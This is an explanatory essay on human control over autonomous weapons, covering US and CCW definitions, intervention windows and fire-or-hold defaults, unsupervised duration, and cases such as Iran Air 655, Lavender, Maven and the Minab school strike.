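# Human control over autonomous weapons: time to intervene, place of use, and the skill of designers and operators

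## What autonomous weapons are and what human control over them means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. An engagement is one attack by the weapon on one target. The operator is whoever activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it during use. Such weapons were in use before the debate about them began. The US Navy brought the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, into service in 1980. It searches for targets, tracks them and fires with no operator input during the engagement, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives this history and adds that armed forces have so far used these systems mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now widening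 the range of both targets and places of use.

Whether people still control an autonomous weapon depends on how much time they have to stop it, where they use it, and how skilled its designers and operators are. "Designers" here means everyone who decides before use how the weapon will behave, including programmers and the people who choose its data.

### Two official definitions

The US Department of Defense issued its first formal policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The current version, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that operators can override, but excludes "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only the individual targets or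 specific groups of targets that an operator has already chosen. The distinction therefore depends on whether the operator or the weapon chooses the individual target. A missile that a crew fires at one particular ship is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. The same missile is autonomous if the crew sends it to search a stretch of sea for any ship of a certain type.

States reached a second definition on 4 September 2026, in the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group calls it a "characterisation" because it regards the wording as provisional. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it from paragraph 25 of the group's final report. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that is able to identify,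 select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the same operative words and treats them as largely the US definition with lethality added.

Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair gave an interpretation that is recorded in a United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, a system counts as an autonomous weapon because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It still counts if a human has set only a category of targets and the system identifies which objects belong to it. That does not apply when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves selected a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. This CCW distinction is close to the American one.

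### How much the definitions cover

A weapon needs little technology to fit the US definition. Once someone lays a landmine, a footstep or a passing vehicle sets it off, and nobody chooses the victim. Lundgren and Wood list landmines among the weapons that the usual definition covers, along with missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Department of Defense exempts mines from its directive, even though the definition's wording covers them. Under the CCW text, it is debatable whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything.

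Interceptors such as the Phalanx easily fit the US definition. They may also fit the CCW definition, even though an incoming missile has nobody on board, because the test is what a weapon is capable of doing. Lundgren and Wood point out that debris from a destroyed target can fall on an inhabited area and kill people. Czechia's delegate foresaw this difficulty and, in the debate of 31 August recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, asked the group to avoid a reading that would automatically include air and missile defences.

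The Israeli Harpy is the clearest case of the three. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case an active radar. Its operators choose the area and the kind of signal, but not the particular radar it attacks.

The CCW wording may cover even more. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. That would have excluded a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several launchers may fire, the components that make up "the weapon" can change from one attack to the next. States might then have to put equipment that is not a weapon through a weapons review, the legal check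 of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Lundgren and Wood think definitions this broad are too imprecise for most purposes. They say the US definition, read literally, would cover a propaganda chatbot that selects users and "engages" them. Narrower definitions have had worse problems. The UK Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no such weapons. Other scholars require that an autonomous weapon be able to change its internal states or rules during use. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so this definition decides the legal question in advance. They grant that the broad definition is useful for discussing basic questions of control.

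The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argues that experience with existing systems can show where the limits on autonomy should lie. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives two reasons why older defensive systems are easier to control. The user is present, sees the surroundings change and can switch the weapon off, and the target profile is simple enough (a projectile in the sky) that the user can tell what might trigger it. These advantages are weaker in weapons that roam, cooperate in swarms or recognise complex targets.

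Sari writes that even an advanced autonomous weapon is generally assumed to compare what its sensors detect with a target profile that people defined beforehand. The weapon's task is then to find an actual object that matches the profile. Software that only advises people is different. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that highlights notable objects for a human operator but cannot act on them.

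### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature sorts weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target before the weapon attacks it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The human's position can change during the use of a single weapon. For example, the crew of a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop when it picks the ship to attack, but out of the loop after launch.

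These labels describe how engineers built the weapon but don't account for time. Whether a supervisor on the loop can stop a strike depends on two quantities. The intervention window is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which the strike can still be stopped. The time needed is how long the human and the system together take to notice, understand, judge, send a command and make it take effect. Suppose the time needed is ten seconds and the window is six. The abort arrives four seconds too late, so a supervisor with a screen, a working abort button and formal authority is still out of the loop in practice.

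A human in the loop can lose control in a similar way. Someone who has a few seconds to approve each target in a stream, and no independent information, may end up approving whatever the machine selects. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, makes this more likely.

### What the law asks of the people who attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on attackers that bear directly on autonomous weapons.

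- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one and to keep civilian harm low. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

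People bear all three duties, which require judgements about a particular attack. Those judgements are difficult when the operator does not know which object the weapon will hit. The United States raised this problem in the CCW expert group under *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), asking when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

Lawyers disagree about when a target must be checked. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete target verification before launch. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it while that target is unknown, and some of it remains open after activation. The proportionality assessment must also wait, because it presupposes a verified military target. Either view makes the passage of time a legal problem. If all the checks come before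 launch, they become outdated. Ireland's delegate argued in the United Nations debate that the operator's assessment degrades the longer and further the weapon operates. If some of the checks come later, either a person must still be able to do them or the machine must.

### Meaningful human control and its rival

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It asked for such control "over individual attacks", which is stricter than requiring control over a weapon in general or over a campaign. The phrase now refers to a disputed standard under which people must have real, not merely formal, control over the use of force.

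Heather Roff, an academic, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the idea more content in a briefing paper for CCW delegates. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From these they derive four elements:

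1. technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
2. accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
3. timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention;
4. accountability to a certain standard.

The third element matches the criterion of time. The environment criterion falls under the second element, and also under the first, because Roff and Moyes insist that nobody can predict what a weapon will do without understanding or controlling the setting where it operates. The skill criterion also falls under the first two elements, since designers have to make the technology predictable and operators have to understand it. None of the three criteria covers accountability.

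In Roff and Moyes's account, "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and for very fast systems they accept intervention by "another system, process, or human". Such a safeguard may work very well, but it is hard to see why one machine stopping another should count as human control at the moment of the strike. They would answer that people also exercise control before and after the attack, through design, training and accountability. Cameroon's delegate rejected part of that answer in the United Nations debate, saying that human design and programming are not enough to establish meaningful control at the moment force is used.

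The phrase "meaningful human control" spread from campaigners to governments. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, reviewed the CCW meeting of September 2020 and found that states in favour of new law often wanted to prohibit weapons that do not allow for such control. The United States uses a different phrase. Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement once, when deciding to launch a weapon, and be unable to influence it afterwards, whereas "control" suggests some continuing influence over the outcome. "Appropriate" also lets the required level of judgement vary with the weapon and the mission. The CCW text of 2026 refers to both control and human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript,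 Türkiye immediately stated that neither term creates a legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law or requires constant direct control.

### Four sources of civilian harm

An autonomous weapon can kill civilians for four quite different reasons, and human control does not help equally with all of them.

An autonomous weapon may cause harm because it malfunctions, as when a sensor fails or a self-destruct mechanism does not fire. It may also cause harm while working as its designers intended, in conditions that nobody foresaw. For example, the enemy may move a radar beside a clinic after a radar-hunting munition has been launched, and the munition then dives on the radar because its signal matches the target profile. Both cases count as unexpected behaviour, meaning behaviour that those responsible for the weapon did not foresee. Harm can also come from human error, as when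 an operator draws the search area wrongly or misreads a display, or from deliberate misuse, as when a commander sends the weapon against civilians and it performs as ordered.

Machine learning makes it harder to distinguish a malfunction from correct operation. An image classifier that labels a tractor as a tank may have no broken parts or faulty code, since it is applying what it learned from its data. Maintenance will not prevent such errors, but broader testing or keeping the weapon away from farmland might help.

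More time to intervene helps against malfunctions, unforeseen conditions and errors, provided that someone notices the problem. A supervisor who sees the weapon heading for the wrong building can intervene without knowing the cause. Restricting where the weapon is used keeps it closer to the conditions its designers planned for, and leaves fewer civilians within reach if something still goes wrong. Skilled designers remove faults and find conditions the weapon handles badly before an enemy does. Skilled operators make fewer mistakes and catch more of the weapon's errors.

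The three criteria do very little to protect against deliberate misuse, since a competent crew with plenty of time can carry out an unlawful order more effectively than an incompetent one. They give some protection if a second person has both the authority and the means to abort, or if designers have built in a geographical limit that the commander cannot lift. Otherwise, protection has to come from discipline, criminal law and the accountability in Roff and Moyes's fourth element.

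### Limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and human-machine interaction

Measures for keeping human control commonly fall into three types. Limits on the weapon restrict its target types, its running time and the number of attacks it can make. Limits on the environment confine it to a certain area, or to places without civilians. Measures for human-machine interaction cover supervision, displays, training and the means to abort. The CCW expert group's 2023 conclusions included elements of all three types. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group wanted states to restrict what the weapons may attack, how long they run and how widely they operate, and to train operators adequately. A later draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), added a defined perimeter, timely deactivation and understandable interfaces.

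Time, environment and skill do not correspond one to one with these groups, and time falls under two of them. The intervention window falls under human-machine interaction, because it exists only if a person receives a warning and can act on it. The unsupervised duration runs from the last moment a human can abort or divert the weapon to the last moment it can strike. It depends largely on limits on the weapon, such as a timer that shuts it down. The environment has its own group, although enforcing a boundary usually requires software inside the weapon.

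Operators' skill falls under human-machine interaction, but designers' skill falls under more than one category. Designers write the target profile, set the timer, program the boundary and lay out the display, which affects whether a supervisor notices that something is wrong.

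## Time to stop a strike before it happens

The intervention window starts at the first usable warning and ends when the strike can no longer be stopped, so it can be much shorter than the time an operator has spent watching. If an operator has watched a drone's video for ten minutes, but the first sign that the target is a school bus appears four seconds before the strike can no longer be stopped, the window is four seconds. The window can extend past launch if the crew can divert the missile in flight. If a weapon has lost its radio link, the crew cannot intervene.

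To stop a strike, an operator must notice a warning, understand it, judge whether the attack should go ahead, send the command and wait for it to take effect. Judging is the hardest of these steps to speed up. Better displays help the operator notice a warning, even while looking at another screen, and understand it. Better engineering reduces the delay on the radio or satellite link and the time that, for example, a missile takes to turn away.

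Human control requires that the time a person needs to abort a strike is nearly always shorter than the time available. Being shorter on average isn't enough, because response times vary a lot and an abort that comes too late doesn't stop the strike.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the window is 15 seconds, and the signal and the abort take 3 of them. That leaves 12 seconds for the operator to notice, understand and judge. Suppose also that decision times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow decisions, with a median of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the time. The share of decisions finished within *t* seconds is then Φ(ln(*t*/8)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 12 seconds this is Φ(0.81), so the operator would decide in time in about 79% of cases.

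In this example, the operator has 12 seconds to decide and takes about 9 on average, but 21% of decisions still come too late. If two alerts arrive together and the operator spends 8 seconds on one, only 4 seconds remain for the other, and the chance of finishing it in time is about 8%.

| Window (seconds) | Left for deciding, after 3 seconds for signal and abort | Decisions finished in time |
|---|---|---|
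| 7 | 4 | 8% |
| 12 | 9 | 59% |
| 15 | 12 | 79% |
| 21 | 18 | 95% |
| 29 | 26 | 99% |

Raising the share from 79% to 99% requires a window nearly twice as long. If the link were three seconds slower, the operator would have 9 seconds instead of 12, and the share would fall from 79% to 59%.

The model probably overestimates the operator's ability to stop a mistaken strike in time, because it treats slow decisions as random. In practice, operators are likely to take longest over ambiguous targets, which are also the ones the weapon is most likely to get wrong.

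### Fire or hold when the operator is silent

If the operator hasn't decided by the deadline, the weapon must either strike or hold fire. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines an armed Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place. Its software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and the operator receives a request to authorise a strike before then. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

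This drone has a fire default, meaning that it attacks unless a person vetoes the attack in time. With a hold default, it would attack only if a person approved, so it would not have attacked the vehicle when the operator didn't respond.

The operator has fifteen seconds under either default, but a late decision endangers civilians under a fire default, because the drone attacks anyway, while under a hold default it lets legitimate targets escape. Suppose that 10 of 100 alerts concern wrong targets, that the timings are those of the worked example, and that the operator always judges correctly if there is time to finish. With a fire default, the drone attacks about 2 of the 10 wrong targets. With a hold default, it attacks none of them, but about 19 of the 90 legitimate targets escape. If the operator has only four seconds for each alert, the drone attacks about 9 of the 10 wrong targets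 with a fire default, and about 83 of the 90 legitimate targets escape with a hold default.

Trabucco objects that requiring approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon, which is to take slow and error-prone human decisions out of targeting. The objection has some merit, because a drone that needs approval for each target arguably isn't an autonomous weapon under the US definition, since the operator has chosen the individual target. But it shows only that holding fire by default has a military disadvantage. In the imagined case, the drone would have missed a chance to strike one vehicle, which it might have followed and attacked later.

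Trabucco concludes that the debate concentrates too much on the operator. The developers who set the system's limits, the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas, and whoever chose the default long before the alert also exercised control. Even the fifteen-second deadline came from the software's prediction of where the vehicle was going, so a five-second error in the prediction would make the deadline wrong by five seconds.

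### Sharkey's case against short vetoes

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects fire defaults with a short veto altogether. Sharkey adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
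| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

The argument rests on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Deliberate thinking needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic thinking then takes over, but it is poorly suited to checking targets. People thinking automatically suppress doubt, invent intentions to fit a story, tend to accept whatever they are offered, and don't consider what evidence is missing. Someone who sees men loading muckrakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. A man shooting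 at a wolf that has been hunting his goats looks like a combatant to an observer who hasn't seen the wolf, and an operator with a few seconds to veto a strike has no time to look around for it.

Under international humanitarian law, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Sharkey also argues that a fire default reverses this presumption, because an operator who is still in doubt when time runs out has, in effect, consented to the attack.

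Sharkey's scale also rules out a simple hold default, which is level 3, because of automation bias. In an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, people who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. A hold default therefore protects civilians when an operator is too slow, but not when the operator approves too readily. Still, the difference between approving a target and choosing one from a list (level 2) seems smaller than Sharkey's scale suggests, because a person with twenty minutes and an independent video feed could deliberate properly at level 3, while a person with five seconds could not do so even at level 2.

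### Where defenders have no slower option

The usual reply to Sharkey is that some defenders cannot wait for human approval. For example, a missile that flies at 700 metres per second and first appears on radar 14 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, and the defenders have to hit it well before then. If the system holds fire by default and the operator does not respond, the missile hits the ship.

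Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, accepts much of Sharkey's account of human psychology but draws the opposite conclusion. Devitt argues that training can speed up drilled reactions to a point, but nobody can speed up reflective judgement, so people should do the reflecting beforehand. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would authorise particular actions for particular future situations. Before signing, they would study the system in exercises and in simulations slowed enough for people to work through each decision.

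Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Defina also writes that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed.

Which of them is right seems to depend on the target. Nobody is aboard an incoming missile, and few civilian objects have a similar speed and path, so people can make most of the judgement in advance. They can't do that for the vehicle in Trabucco's example, because whether it is a lawful target depends on who is inside and who is nearby at that moment. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such directives to work. Even in missile defence, Sharkey blames the demand for fast vetoes for the Patriot missile system's shooting down of two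 allied aircraft during the Iraq war. The reply therefore justifies firing by default at missiles only while the crew can keep aircraft from being mistaken for them. It doesn't support short vetoes for attacks on people or vehicles.

### Experiments on time pressure

There is little direct evidence of how time limits affect decisions about targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, that was presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst.

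The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the cases where they received advice, and the civilians in 23%. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change it when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the results as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

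The experiment shows less about time, because the researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was hidden. The results therefore don't show the effect of the three extra seconds alone. The comparison between civilians and cadets also has a weakness. In practice rounds without a time limit, the cadets were right 77% of the time, but the civilians were right only 52% of the time, about what they would get by guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from any source.

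Waiting for better advice also takes time. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes a virtual-reality task in which participants look for targets from a simulated drone flying at 25 metres. Depending on the block of trials, an AI marks each object either at once, with 78% accuracy, or after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, with 90% accuracy. In the worked example above, a delay of 1.6 seconds would reduce the share of decisions finished in time from 79% to 70%. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the delay depends on the default. Under a hold default, the attacker gets better advice but loses some targets. Under a fire default, more attacks go ahead before anyone has finished checking them.

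*Don't blame me*, a 2026 experiment on the oversight of civilian drones, had participants watch ten 40-second flight videos. In each video, a sound signalled that the drone was handing over control to them. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. The experiment studied how responsible participants felt afterwards and did not vary the time limit.

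None of these study designs varies only the time operators have to decide. A direct test would show the same targets to similar operators, randomly assign them time limits of, say, 5, 15 or 60 seconds, and count the wrong approvals. Until someone runs that test, the case against very short windows rests mainly on general psychology and on accidents.

### Iran Air 655

One of the best-known accidents shows that having more time to decide does not always prevent a mistaken strike. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes. People made the decision to fire, so the ship in effect had a hold default, and the crew had minutes to act rather than the seconds available to Trabucco's operator.

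According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. This is the reverse of automation bias. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) recounts that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft.

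Control therefore requires both that the crew have enough time to make an independent check and that they use it to do so. In this case, a crew that trusted the machine's identification would not have fired, which is evidence against the common assumption in this debate that adding a human decision always makes an attack safer for civilians.

### Review time per target

Systems that only advise people about what to attack are not autonomous weapons, because people order the strikes. They have no intervention window in the strict sense, but reviewers must still have more time for each target than they need to check it properly. A machine that produces targets quickly can reduce the time available without anyone deciding to do so.

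Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants, is the most cited example. +972 Magazine, an Israeli–Palestinian outlet, reported in 2024 that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If that is accurate, the officers did little verification. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. The two explanations are compatible, because commanders who accept less certain matches get a longer list of targets, which leaves the same staff less time for each name.

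The American Maven Smart System works on a larger scale. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. Analysts check the labels, and a user can then compare available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, that is ten times what was possible before.

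At 1,000 targets a day, a force averages one target every 86 seconds. Each reviewer can have longer than that to check a target, because many people can review targets at once. If *N* reviewers work in parallel and each target needs *k* of them, a reviewer has on average 86 × *N*/*k* seconds per target. With 20 reviewers and one review per target, that is 29 minutes. With 200 reviewers, it is almost five hours. Reviewers may also have done some of this work before the war began.

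The figure can also mislead in the other direction. If every target had to pass one senior officer that day, that officer had at most 86 seconds for each on average, however long the analysts had spent. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, but that total doesn't show how many of them checked targets in Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes, and this average can mislead in the same ways.

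Outside accounts of the actual review times conflict, and none gives a measurement. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. A Palantir executive, quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, told the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision, but that could be true however short the review is.

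### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Klare at more than 170 people. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

The causes of the strike on the Iranian school are in dispute. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that the school had once been part of a military base, that US intelligence maps did not show it had long since become a school, and that it had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". The sources in Semafor's *Humans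 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts overlap more than the argument about blame suggests, since all of them are consistent with a person approving a target based on old information. Apparently, someone could have caught the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The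 information was years out of date, so it could have been corrected long before a reviewer had a few minutes to check it on the day. If the sources are right, hurry led people to skip a check that they had time to do, perhaps not for every target on the list, but certainly for one that carried a warning.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. There is little sign so far that faster targeting has made civilians safer. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced Maven there. The timing doesn't prove that the software caused the rise, but the rise counts against the claim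 that such tools reduce harm by themselves.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Automated checks could help, because software can compare the dates of all the images on a long list in seconds. But the CNN account suggests that the platform already produced such warnings and that planners could proceed without answering them. More warnings would leave that weakness in place. A hold default would address it more directly by blocking any target with outdated intelligence until a named person rechecks it.

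## How long a weapon operates without human contact

Unsupervised duration is the time between a human's last chance to abort or divert a weapon and the last moment it can strike. It measures how old the human judgement behind a strike may be, whereas the intervention window measures whether anyone can still revise that judgement. A weapon can do badly on one measure and well on the other. For example, a crew with two seconds to stop a missile launch has almost no intervention window, but if the missile hits within a minute, little will have changed since the launch. Planners may spend weeks preparing an attack with a munition that nobody can recall, but it may still strike on information that is hours old.

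The definition of unsupervised duration comes from *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook 2019), a paper by a US Air Force lawyer. Cook counts up to the last moment when the weapon is authorised to strike or is capable of striking, which can be different times. If a commander authorises six hours for a munition with fuel for ten, the duration is six hours only if something reliably stops the munition at that point. The human judgement behind a strike may also be older than the unsupervised duration, because an operator who could have intervened may not have looked at the target for some time.

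### From minutes to decades

| Weapon | Unsupervised duration | What people choose beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| HARM anti-radar missile | About 4.5 minutes | A known or likely radar |
| Harpy loitering munition | About 2.5 hours | An area and a type of radar signal |
| ACTUV submarine hunter, as planned | Reportedly up to 90 days | A patrol area and a type of submarine |
| Landmine | No limit | A place |

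The times for the HARM and the Harpy come from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Both are fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance from the crew after launch. A crew firing a HARM has a particular radar in mind and can consider whether it stands in a town, while a Harpy crew can only judge what attacks on radars would do in the area in general, and makes that judgement longer before the attack.

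Cook cites more than 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979 from landmines that Soviet forces laid during their war there. Many of the victims stepped on a mine years after the soldiers who laid it had left.

The 90-day figure for ACTUV needs a correction. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme to build an uncrewed vessel that could trail submarines. It built the 40-metre *Sea Hunter*, a surface ship that carries no weapons, whereas Cook describes an unmanned submarine that would have to surface to contact an operator. The programme manager told reporters that a human would be "in control, but not joy sticking the vessel around", according to Fortune (2016). DARPA completed the programme in 2018 and gave the ship to the Office of Naval Research, according to a release in Deagel's *Sea Hunter Delivered to US Navy for Further Development* (2018).

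Leidos (2026), the developer of *Sea Hunter*, reports that the ship travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously between Hawaii and San Diego in connection with the RIMPAC 2026 naval exercise. A similar vessel, *Seahawk*, has deployed with an American carrier strike group and can switch between communication paths so that people keep remote control. Such a ship can stay at sea for roughly ninety days without resupply, but no weapon has run for that long without human contact under this programme. An armed version is conceivable, since another Leidos vessel test-fired a missile in 2021, but that test doesn't show that a ship can find and choose its own targets.

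### How information goes out of date

Suppose a commander confirms that a place is free of civilians and then loses contact with the weapon. If civilians arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Civilian arrivals per hour | Chance after 6 minutes | Chance after 2.5 hours | Time until the chance reaches 1% |
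|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (one in six weeks) | 0.01% | 0.25% | 10 hours |
| 0.1 (one in ten hours) | 1% | 22% | 6 minutes |
| 10 (one in six minutes) | 63% | Nearly 100% | 4 seconds |

A time limit is therefore of little use unless the place is also specified. Operating for two and a half hours in the emptiest of these places carries a quarter of the risk of operating for six minutes in the middle one. In the busiest, even a fire-and-forget missile operates for too long. Over 90 days, the chance of an arrival reaches 88% even at the lowest rate. The factors that make arrivals likely vary with the deployment environment.

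Real arrivals are less regular than the formula assumes. Families travel together, and a daily average hides the rush in the half hour when a school opens. The formula also counts people who have come and gone. With 0.1 arrivals per hour and an average visit of half an hour, the chance that somebody is present after two and a half hours is about 5% instead of 22%, and it hardly rises after that. If people come to stay, as when a family returns to its house, the risk keeps growing the longer the weapon operates.

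### Damage before anyone can correct a fault

A weapon that runs unsupervised can repeat a mistake. Scharre asks how much damage a failed autonomous system could do before a human could correct it, leaving aside law and ethics. The damage depends on the warhead, the kind of target, the speed of attacks, the ammunition on board, the weapon's reach and the time people need to react.

If a faulty weapon carries out one wrongful engagement every 30 seconds and its crew needs four minutes to halt it, it will carry out eight. A crew that halts it in two minutes still allows four. A cap of two engagements would stop the weapon after one minute, however slow the crew is.

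Four minutes may be optimistic, because people must understand a fault before they can correct it. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators reacted within seconds but took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

Scharre compares several weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor. A Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so it can hit at most one wrong target. A reusable drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each target, the drone could patrol for just as long, but the person could refuse further attacks after the first mistake. Long flights are therefore much less dangerous if people keep control of each attack.

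The danger grows when a force uses many identical weapons, because a software flaw in one is probably present in all of them. Even if each weapon is limited to two engagements, fifty of them could carry out 100 wrongful ones. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would all make the same mistake.

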